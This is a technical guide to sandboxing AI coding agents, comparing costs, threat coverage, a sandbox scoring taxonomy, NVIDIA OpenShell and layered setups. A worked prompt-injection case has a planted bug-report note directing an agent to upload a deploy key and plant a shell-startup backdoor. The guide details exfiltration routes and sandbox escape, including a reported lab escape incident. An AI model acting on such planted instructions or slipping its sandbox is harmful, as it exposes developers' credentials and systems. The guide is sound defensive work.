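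Pools work badly for very large bursts. One DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes at once, and keeping that many idle would waste a lot of memory. DeepSeek focused instead on creating sandboxes quickly, and it can create more than 5,000 a second.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much memory idle sandboxes use on a server with 16 processor cores and 256 GiB of memory. Keeping a container ready for every tool took up to 80.6 GiB, about twice the 40.4 GiB needed when containers started on request. But starting them on request meant that the slowest 1% of sessions took at least 257 seconds under the heaviest load.

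SpecBox predicts which tool the agent will need. It scans the model's output as it appears for words associated with each tool, so the container can start before the model has finished its request. It also uses records of earlier sessions to predict which tool will come next. This cut the slowest sessions to 89 seconds, but some of the improvement came from reusing the results of repeated requests, so it overstates the benefit of starting containers early. SpecBox's memory use peaked at 49.4 GiB. The paper reports a saving of 45.9% over containers that are always ready, but its peak figures give 39%.

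Readie, the system that Sivaraman and colleagues built, keeps snapshots on disk instead of idle sandboxes in memory. Each snapshot is a gVisor container with a common set of Python packages already loaded. When a script arrives, Readie picks the snapshot with the shortest estimated startup time:

startup time = 0.32 seconds + 0.0031 seconds for each MB in the snapshot + time to load missing packages

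Restoring a 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.63 seconds by this estimate. A larger snapshot would contain more of the packages a script might need, but every script that used it would take longer to start. Readie's choice of snapshots was based on an analysis of 15,299 earlier scripts.

In the main test, 33 snapshots and their packages fitted in 15 GB of storage. Scripts were ready to run in 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds using one large shared image and 17 seconds when each sandbox installed its own packages. Scripts from a different source took 1.9 seconds on average. On three sets of agent tasks, Readie cut the total time, including the work itself, from 4.40 to 3.35 hours. All these tests used Python data-science code, so a company working in other languages would have to build and test its own snapshots.

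### Paying for idle time

A team that rents sandboxes by the second may pay for a lot of idle time. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the model's reasoning took 40–45% of the total time, and the sandbox did little during it. The service could pause the sandbox during these gaps, but saving and restoring it also costs money.

*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) estimates this trade-off using Amazon's billing rules for AWS Lambda MicroVMs. Pausing the sandbox after a shorter wait lowered processor and memory charges but raised snapshot charges. An ideal system could cut the bill to a third of the cost of leaving the sandbox running, but customers can't count on that saving yet because it assumes better technology for pausing.

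A company that runs its own servers pays for them whether agents use them or not. DeepSeek limits this waste by owning only enough servers for normal demand and renting more for peaks. When its own servers are more than 80% busy, it sends some new sandboxes to the cloud. In one part of the system, 200 rented machines take about 30% of the overflow at peak times. Smaller companies could combine their own servers with rented capacity too, but they would have to maintain images in both places.

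### Staff time

With a hosted service, the provider patches the servers, but the customer still has to maintain setup scripts, network rules and credentials, and monitor spending.

A company that hosts its own containers also has to do the patching, rebuild images, delete old ones and investigate sandboxes that run out of memory. Its staff can easily fall behind, as Arrakis's developers did with Cloud Hypervisor. Updates can also interrupt agents. Half of DeepSeek's containers finish within about 17 minutes, but 1% last more than three hours, so an operator restarting a server must wait for those agents or save their work first.

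Kernel rules need less upkeep because kernel fixes arrive with the laptop's normal updates. Somebody still has to update the launcher and maintain a shared set of rules, particularly when the company adopts a new tool.

### An example with 20 developers

Suppose that each of 20 developers runs four agents at once, so the company needs 80 sandboxes. Each has two processors and 4 GB of memory and runs for 120 hours a month, or six hours on each of 20 working days. The prices and staff hours in this example are round assumptions rather than current quotes:

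- A hosted service charges $0.05 an hour per processor and $0.015 an hour per GB of memory, so each sandbox costs $0.16 an hour.
- Two servers with 256 GB of memory each cost $600 a month apiece, and the 80 sandboxes need 320 GB in total.
- Staff time costs $100 an hour.

| Monthly cost | Hosted workspaces | Self-hosted containers | Local kernel rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | $1,536 | $1,200 | No extra machines |
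| Staff time | 4 hours, $400 | 20 hours, $2,000 | 8 hours, $800 |
| Total | $1,936 | $3,200 | $800 |

The totals leave out the fees for the language model, which would be the same in all three cases.

On these assumptions, the hosted service is cheaper than self-hosting at 120 hours a month, even though its machines cost more. But the hosted bill rises by $12.80 for each extra hour that all 80 sandboxes run, while the self-hosted cost stays the same. The two are equal when:

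hours per sandbox = (server cost + cost of extra staff time) ÷ (number of sandboxes × hosted price per hour)

The servers cost $1,200 and the 16 extra staff hours cost $1,600. Dividing the $2,800 total by $12.80 gives 219 hours a month, or about 11 hours on each working day. Self-hosting would therefore suit a team whose agents work through the evening or overnight, but not one that uses them only during office hours.

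The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Server cost, $1,200 a month | 172 hours | 313 hours |
| Extra staff time, 16 hours a month | 156 hours | 344 hours |
| Hosted price, $0.16 an hour | 438 hours | 109 hours |

Halving or doubling the hosted price has the largest effect, but a team can look up that price before deciding. Staff time is much harder to predict, and varying it over its plausible range changes the break-even point most. If self-hosting needed no extra staff time, it would become cheaper after 94 hours of use a month. If it took 80 extra staff hours a month, about half of one person's job, the break-even point would rise to 719 hours of use, out of about 730 in a month.

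How a provider charges for idle time could matter nearly as much. If pausing cut the average hosted price to a third, the break-even point would rise from 219 to 656 hours, and self-hosting would save money only for agents that ran almost constantly.

A larger company can spread the staff time over more agents. With 200 developers, ten times as many servers and twice the extra staff time, self-hosting would become cheaper at 119 hours a month, though the two options would still cost almost the same at 120.

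Local kernel rules cost the least in this example, as long as the developers' laptops have enough memory for four agents. The laptops must also stay switched on, which makes this option less suitable for overnight work. If each developer lost just half an hour a month to commands that the rules wrongly blocked, that would add $1,000 and bring the total to $1,800, close to the cost of the hosted service.

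## Which threats does each kind stop, and how can a team combine them?

A sandbox that costs little to run is still a poor choice if it doesn't protect against the threat a team worries about most. The table shows how four arrangements handle the eight threats. "Stops" means the harm would require a flaw in the sandbox itself. "Limits" means the sandbox closes some routes and leaves others open. The entries assume that the developer shares only the project folder and avoids privileged mode.

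| Threat | Kernel-capability sandbox | Ordinary container | Container with a second kernel | Remote workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | Limits. Protects files outside the writable folders, but the project only with copy-on-write | Limits. Protects everything except the mounted project | Limits. Clone mode also protects the original repository | Stops it on the laptop. Branch rules decide what the agent can damage on GitHub |
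| Theft of secrets or data | Limits, if the rules block reads of the home folder and restrict the network | Limits. Hides the home folder, but leaves the network open by default | Limits. Hides the home folder, and the rest depends on network rules | Limits. The laptop's keys are absent, but the source code and the session's tokens are present |
| Persistence on the host | Limits. Protects `~/.zshrc`, but Git hooks in the project need a read-only rule | Limits. Leaves Git hooks in the mounted project exposed | Limits. Clone mode keeps hooks inside, but the developer may run the agent's code | Limits. Hooks stay behind, but the developer may run downloaded code |
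| Attack on the host kernel | Limits, if the launcher adds a strict seccomp filter | Limits, through the default seccomp profile | Stops it, unless the attacker also breaks the Sentry or the virtual machine monitor | Stops it on the laptop. The server depends on its own mechanism |
| Crossing between tenants | Limits. Hides other tenants' files, but everyone shares a kernel | Limits. Hides other tenants' files and processes, but everyone shares a kernel | Limits. Separates the kernels, but not the processor | Does not address. Depends on the mechanism and on who shares the server |
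| Misuse of granted access | Does not address. The rules permit the action | Does not address. The agent has the same permission inside | Does not address. The action needs no kernel flaw | Does not address. Branch rules and approvals can narrow the permission |
| Attacks on outside systems | Limits, if a proxy filters by host name. Landlock alone filters only by port | Does not address by default, because the network is open | Does not address without a network policy | Limits. A hosted machine is outside the office network, and other sites depend on the allowlist |
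| Exhaustion of resources | Does not address with Landlock alone. Needs control groups | Stops it, if the developer sets memory and process limits | Stops it, if the sandbox has fixed limits | Stops it on the laptop. The server needs limits and the account needs a spending cap |

A second kernel mainly protects against attacks on the host kernel, and it also makes it harder for an attack to cross between tenants. The risk of theft, persistence and attacks on outside systems depends more on what the developer shares with the sandbox and which connections the sandbox allows. To limit misuse of granted access, a team can narrow the agent's permissions and require a person's approval before an action takes effect.

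The remote workspace has the most "stops" entries because those entries concern the developer's laptop. Part of the risk has moved to a server, and if many users share that server's kernel, a single flaw in it could expose all their work.

### One planted instruction in four sandboxes

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test in `~/project`. In a note added to the bug report, a stranger claims that the test needs a "deployment check" and tells the agent to upload `~/.ssh/deploy_key` to a website and add a line to `~/.zshrc` that downloads and runs a script. Anyone with the key can release software to the company's servers. The agent tries to follow both instructions. Without a sandbox, both steps would work, and the attacker's script would run the next time the developer opened a terminal.

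In a kernel-capability sandbox with strict rules, such as Sandlock's defaults, the kernel blocks the agent from reading the key or changing `~/.zshrc`. Under the defaults that Claude Code introduced in October 2025, the agent could read the key but couldn't change `~/.zshrc`, and the network filter would block an upload to an unlisted site. But if the developer had allowed GitHub, the agent might be able to post the key in a comment there. Both steps would succeed if the developer approved a request to rerun the command outside the sandbox.

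In an ordinary container, `~` is the container's own home folder, which holds no deployment key. The agent can add the line to the container's `~/.zshrc`, but the developer's terminal never reads that file. But if the developer has passed the key in as an environment variable so that a deployment script works, the agent could send it anywhere, because Docker leaves the network open by default. A better-informed attacker would also put the malicious line in one of the project's Git hooks, which the developer's own Git would run on the host.

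gVisor and microVMs give the same results, since neither step attacks a kernel. The second kernel matters if the attacker adds a third step, such as exploiting a kernel flaw to read the host's disk. The clone mode in Docker Sandboxes does help with the Git hook, which stays in the agent's private copy. It doesn't help if the developer has left the deployment key in the project's `.env` file.

On a remote machine, the agent can't reach the laptop's key or its `~/.zshrc`. But the team may have stored a deployment key with the remote environment. Codex cloud removes its stored secrets before the agent starts and blocks the agent's network access by default. In Claude Code's cloud, an agent could read a key stored as an ordinary environment variable and send it to any permitted site that accepts uploads. The agent could also hide the attacker's command in the repaired test, which the developer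 would run on the laptop after downloading the branch.

Repairing a test doesn't require permission to deploy software, so the best protection in all four cases is to keep the deployment key out of the sandbox. The developer still has to check the repaired test before running it elsewhere.

### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

A team comparing products can break the question down further with a scoring scheme from March 2026. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* divides a sandbox's defences into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4:

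| Layer | What it covers | A weaker example | A stronger example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host | Container on the host's kernel (2) | MicroVM (4) |
| Resource limits | Memory, processor time and disk | Session with a time limit (2) | Fixed share of a virtual machine (4) |
| Filesystem boundary | Files the agent can read, write or delete | Virtual file system inside an ordinary program (2) | Separate disk with no host files (4) |
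| Network boundary | Systems the agent can contact | Proxy settings that a program can ignore (1) | No network device (4) |
| Credentials | Secrets the agent can see | Filtered environment variables (2) | Credential proxy outside the sandbox (4) |
| Action governance | What the agent does with its access | List of forbidden commands (1) | Agent that can propose changes but not carry them out (3) |
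| Observability | Records of what the agent did | Start and stop times (1) | Log of network traffic, system calls and tool use (3) |

A score of 0 means no restriction. A restriction scores 1 if the agent's program can ignore it or if the restriction has a built-in bypass. At 2, a separate program enforces the restriction, and an operator can change it while the sandbox runs. At 3, the kernel enforces a rule that nobody, including the operator, can loosen during the session. At 4, hardware enforces the separation, or the protected thing isn't in the sandbox. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust each layer.

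The taxonomy uses fixed rules to work out threat coverage from the strength scores. For example, a product addresses data theft only if its filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an introduction by the scheme's author, georgebuilds, gives E2B 4 for compute isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets in environment variables. It calls a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials the most common setup and "a false sense of security".

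The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the highest score at each layer. This works well for finding gaps, but it shows little about how much a second product helps where the first already has a score. In one of the author's examples, adding nono to Claude Code gives the same scores as nono alone, as if Claude Code's sandbox contributed nothing. But nono's rules have to allow everything the agent program needs, while Claude Code's can be tighter for each command, so Claude Code's inner sandbox could still help if the two work together.

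### Whether "irreversible" rules deserve a higher score

In the taxonomy, sandboxes that use Landlock, seccomp or Seatbelt score 3 for compute isolation, the same as gVisor, while plain namespaces score 2. Landlock, seccomp and Seatbelt score higher than namespaces because a process can't remove their rules once they apply.

Neither the agent nor a tired developer can loosen a Landlock rule halfway through a session. That is a good reason to give Landlock a 3 for the filesystem layer, where the main danger is that an agent reaches a forbidden file. According to the taxonomy's own text, however, compute isolation depends on the size of the attack surface shared with the host. An irreversible rule doesn't necessarily make that surface smaller. Landlock hardly shrinks it, and how much seccomp shrinks it depends on the filter.

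The taxonomy counts a product as addressing privilege escalation if it scores at least 3 for compute isolation and 2 for resource limits. Landlock with control groups meets these thresholds, even though the kernel enforces both protections and the taxonomy's first example of privilege escalation is an attack that exploits a kernel flaw.

Two reviewers could also follow the taxonomy's rules and score the same container differently. Docker's default containers combine namespaces with seccomp, which scores 3 in the taxonomy's list of mechanisms. But under another of its rules, reviewers should give a container 2 unless they have evidence of gVisor, Kata, Firecracker or something equivalent.

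NVIDIA argues for kernel rules on the grounds that Landlock and seccomp work below Docker's container boundary and independently of it. This is partly right. If a bug in runc lets a process escape its container, the process's Landlock rules may still apply. But a kernel flaw could defeat both the container and the rules.

Two scores would be clearer, one for how hard a restriction is to loosen and another for how much host code the agent can reach. Under the current scoring, a team worried about kernel attacks shouldn't treat a 3 for Landlock as equal to a 3 for gVisor.

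The introduction gives Claude Code a 3 for compute isolation, even though the taxonomy limits any product with an "escape hatch" to 1 and Claude Code can ask to rerun a blocked command outside its sandbox. The score may be for Claude Code with that option turned off, since the taxonomy rates each product in its strongest mode. A developer who leaves the option on has a weaker sandbox than the score suggests.

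In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, Coder's chief executive praises the taxonomy but identifies two gaps. No layer covers what happens after a sandbox fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing its credentials. The observability layer is scored on what the system records, but not on how soon a person notices a problem. Coder sells remote workspaces, so he has a commercial interest in how buyers compare them, but both criticisms seem fair.

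He also points out that nearly all the published scores come from documentation. The project supplies a program, `ast-probe`, that tests a sandbox from inside, but it can misclassify some virtual machines as unprotected and can't detect monitoring on the host.

### What each layer adds

A team can combine the three kinds of sandbox most naturally by applying kernel rules to each command, running each task in a container or microVM, and giving each user a remote machine.

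Kernel rules set for each command let permissions change within a task, so tests can run without the network access that `npm install` needed. The rules can also keep Git hooks and the agent's own settings read-only throughout. A container around the whole task can't easily make these distinctions, because its settings have to allow everything that any command in the task needs.

A separate container for each task adds its own file system and firm limits on memory and processes. When the task ends, the developer deletes the container along with any malicious package the agent installed. Separate containers also keep an agent reading a stranger's code away from one working on a private project. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes three agents that each run in their own gVisor sandbox, as does the chat server they communicate through. This separates their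 files and processes, but one agent could still pass a planted instruction to another in a chat message. A second kernel adds another barrier against kernel attacks.

Giving each user a remote machine moves the work off their laptop and keeps it separate from their colleagues' work. If an agent gets through both inner layers, it reaches a machine that holds only one person's projects. The company can also control the network and collect logs in one place.

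The credential proxy, network filter and logs should be outside the agent's container or microVM. According to the taxonomy, an agent that escapes can bypass any control enforced inside that boundary, but an external control may still work.

### NVIDIA OpenShell as a working combination

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source system for running agents, applies kernel rules inside a container or virtual machine, on either a laptop or a remote cluster. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes three main parts. The developer uses a command-line program to send requests to the gateway, the control plane that creates sandboxes and distributes policies. A supervisor inside each sandbox starts the agent and enforces the policy.

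According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, as it stood in June 2026, the supervisor prepares a sandbox in this order:

1. It uses administrator rights to set up a separate network for the sandbox.
2. It blocks itself from making some dangerous system calls, such as those that mount file systems or load kernel modules.
3. It starts a child process, which joins the separate network.
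4. The child gives up its administrator rights and becomes an ordinary user.
5. It turns off core dumps, which could write secrets from memory to disk.
6. It applies the Landlock rules. By default, system folders such as `/usr` are read-only, and only `/sandbox` and `/tmp` are writable.
7. It adds a stricter seccomp filter before the agent runs.

The order matters because each restriction can break a later step. For example, the child needs files in `/etc` to change its user identity, so step 4 would fail if a Landlock policy had already blocked those files.

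The separate network leads only to a proxy, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't reach the internet directly. The proxy checks each connection's destination and port, and which program opened it. It records a fingerprint of that program's file on first use and refuses its later connections if somebody replaces the file. Renaming a blocked `curl` therefore wouldn't help an attacker, but an approved copy of `git` can still send whatever the agent gives it.

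Two of OpenShell's defaults are weaker than a team might expect. If the kernel lacks Landlock, OpenShell records a serious warning and runs the agent without the file rules, unless the operator has chosen `hard_requirement`. When the proxy inspects individual web requests, it logs forbidden ones but lets them through until the operator switches from `audit` to `enforce`. NVIDIA recommends starting with `audit` to find mistakes in the rules. That is sensible during a trial, but if the team forgets to switch, the proxy will log a theft without blocking it.

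NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* explains how to choose the outer layer. OpenShell can use Docker, Podman, Kubernetes or a microVM, and on Kubernetes it creates its sandboxes through the Agent Sandbox project. Selecting Kata Containers there gives a team the full combination: kernel rules inside a container, inside a virtual machine, on a remote cluster. The microVM option uses libkrun, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested in microsandbox. They found that libkrun leaves the operator to harden its host process, so a team should check whether its installation adds any hardening.

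OpenShell is changing quickly, so details from June may no longer apply. Version 0.1.7 was current by late November 2026, and NVIDIA said the 0.1 series had introduced new isolation features. NVIDIA's *Installation* lists a native Windows version that was still under development.

### Missing kernel features

A microVM's guest kernel can be much older than the host's. The E2B sandboxes in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study ran Linux 6.1, which supports Landlock version 2 at most. A launcher there couldn't use Landlock to restrict TCP ports or prevent an agent from emptying a file. Sandlock requires Landlock version 6, so it wouldn't start in E2B, but it could run in microsandbox, where the guest kernel was Linux 6.12. According to Ubuntu's manual, the kernel must also have Landlock enabled at boot, which a program inside a container can't do. A launcher based on Salaün's sample code would skip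 unsupported rules and continue, so a team could wrongly believe it had an inner layer of protection.

An outer sandbox can also block what an inner one needs. Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* suggests running Codex's sandbox inside OpenShell inside Docker Sandboxes, so that each layer catches what the others miss. But OpenShell blocks new user namespaces and the system call that programs commonly use to add seccomp filters, according to its June documentation. Codex's bubblewrap sandbox and Sandlock's supervisor would therefore probably fail to start inside it. A launcher that uses only Landlock is more likely to work, because OpenShell's list of blocked calls doesn't include Landlock's.

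Sometimes an operator has to weaken the outer layer for the inner one to work. OpenShell's standard Kubernetes installation turns off AppArmor for the agent's container, because AppArmor could stop the supervisor from setting up its network. This may be a good exchange, but the team loses AppArmor's independent set of rules when it gains OpenShell's.

Other settings fail silently. gVisor ignores any AppArmor profile assigned to a container, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov. In June 2026, OpenShell's microVM option accepted but ignored a sandbox's `--cpu` and `--memory` settings, so operators had to set CPU and memory in the gateway's configuration instead. The best check is to test each restriction from inside the combined sandbox, for example by trying to read a forbidden file or use more memory than the limit allows.

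### Duplicate policies

If a team uses two network filters, each request has to pass both. If a developer adds a package registry to OpenShell's list but not to the outer sandbox's, the download still fails, and the error may not show which filter blocked it. Developers may then be tempted to loosen both filters until the download works. Inspecting encrypted traffic twice causes similar trouble, because the inner proxy has to trust the certificates that the outer proxy generates.

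Different people may also own the two policies. Red Hat compares a secure agent system to nesting dolls, in which each layer has a different owner and fails in a different way. A platform team might remove a site from the outer allowlist without knowing that an agent depends on it. It might also leave a dangerous site on the list because it believes the inner policy blocks that site.

A team can avoid most of this by using each layer for a different task. The outer layer could hold a short company-wide list of permitted sites, and the inner layer could restrict which commands may use them. NVIDIA also offers a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits the operator has set or to find an action that exceeds them. It can check only the permissions the operator has described to it, so it could miss a forgotten folder mount.

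Approvals also widen a policy over time. When an operator approves a new destination in OpenShell, the permission lasts until somebody deletes the sandbox. A sandbox that runs for months could end up with a much longer list of allowed destinations than anyone would have approved at the start.

### Shared failure points

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, two layers each have a 2% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.04%. If half of each layer's risk comes from flaws in the same kernel, the chance that one flaw defeats both is 1%, or 25 times as high. Landlock, seccomp and namespaces on one kernel therefore give less protection than three independent barriers would.

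OpenShell's supervisor is a different kind of shared failure point. In the design NVIDIA described in May 2026, it ran inside the sandbox with the agent, where it applied the file rules, ran the network proxy and handled credentials. An attacker who took over the supervisor could have defeated several layers at once. In October NVIDIA described this enforcement as outside the "agent workload", so newer versions may separate enforcement from the agent more fully. The gateway is even more sensitive, because whoever controls it can change the network policy of every sandbox it manages.

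The shared project folder can also undo layers of protection. NVIDIA warns that mounting a host folder may cancel OpenShell's file rules, and it disables such mounts by default.

### A setup for a single developer

A developer working on their own code can start with the kernel-capability sandbox built into their agent, or with nono. The rules should block reads of the home folder, keep Git hooks read-only and limit network access to a few sites. The agent's token should cover only one repository. Before a long session, the developer should push their work to a branch that the agent can't change. For an unfamiliar repository, a microVM in clone mode is safer.

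The taxonomy is stricter, requiring a microVM for all untrusted code and counting anything an agent generates as untrusted, so almost every session would need one. Kernel rules are still a reasonable choice for familiar projects because they stop mistakes and simple planted instructions with much less friction, and developers are more likely to keep using them.

A kernel flaw would still expose everything on the laptop. The agent could also send private code through a permitted site or hide something harmful in a change that the developer then runs.

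### A setup for a company team

A company can give each user a remote workspace, run each task there in a microVM or Kata container, and apply kernel rules to individual commands. Packages should come from an internal mirror, and a credential proxy should hold the keys. A second person should approve changes before they reach the main branch. If the company uses OpenShell, it should select `hard_requirement` for file rules and `enforce` for web requests once it has tested them.

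The gateway needs a separate login for each person. NVIDIA warns against treating a shared connection certificate as proof of identity on Kubernetes, because this would blur the boundary between users and sandboxes. Team features are fairly new. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *About Gateways and Sandboxes* said cloud gateways weren't yet suitable for shared team access, but by October NVIDIA was offering separate workspaces and permissions for teams.

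The control plane remains a single target, and an attacker who steals an administrator's login may not need to break any sandbox. A busy reviewer could also approve a harmful change, which would then run with the company's permissions.

### A setup for a multi-tenant product

A company that runs agents for its customers should give each session its own microVM and never reuse one for another customer. Customers should not share caches or snapshots either, unless the company builds them from trusted files. The virtual machine monitor should run as an ordinary user under its own seccomp filter, so that an attacker who breaks out of the guest still has restricted access to the host. Each session also needs fixed limits on memory, processes and spending.

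The network filter must keep agents away from the company's internal systems, including the metadata service, which can hand out credentials on many cloud servers. OpenShell's proxy always blocks this service's usual internal address, even if an operator tries to allow it.

These measures do not protect against flaws in the monitor, leaks through the processor or attacks on the control plane. Customers with especially sensitive code may want their own servers.

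### A setup for tests of highly capable agents

A laboratory testing whether an agent can attack computers should expect it to attack the sandbox too. The agent should run in a virtual machine on dedicated hardware, with no route to the internet or the laboratory's other systems. Packages and practice targets should be local copies, and every credential should be fake. The model can run on the same isolated network, as in Perot and Chen's example, where the agents use local models in gVisor sandboxes.

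Any service the agent can contact is part of the sandbox's boundary. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, that service was a proxy with a previously unknown flaw, according to TechRadar's article. The author claims that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome, but he concedes that the public accounts leave out most of what he would need to assess it, so the claim is hard to check.

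He recommends an automatic shutdown, backed by outside auditors and a safety officer who can also stop the test. The automatic shutdown matters most because an agent can act much faster than a person can read an alert. The monitoring should run on separate hardware and be able to cut off power or the network without help from the sandbox.

An unknown flaw in the virtual machine monitor or the processor could still let the agent escape its virtual machine, and staff could carry something harmful out with the results. Strict isolation also makes the test less realistic. An agent that fails against local practice targets might do better on the open internet, so a laboratory could underestimate what the agent can do.
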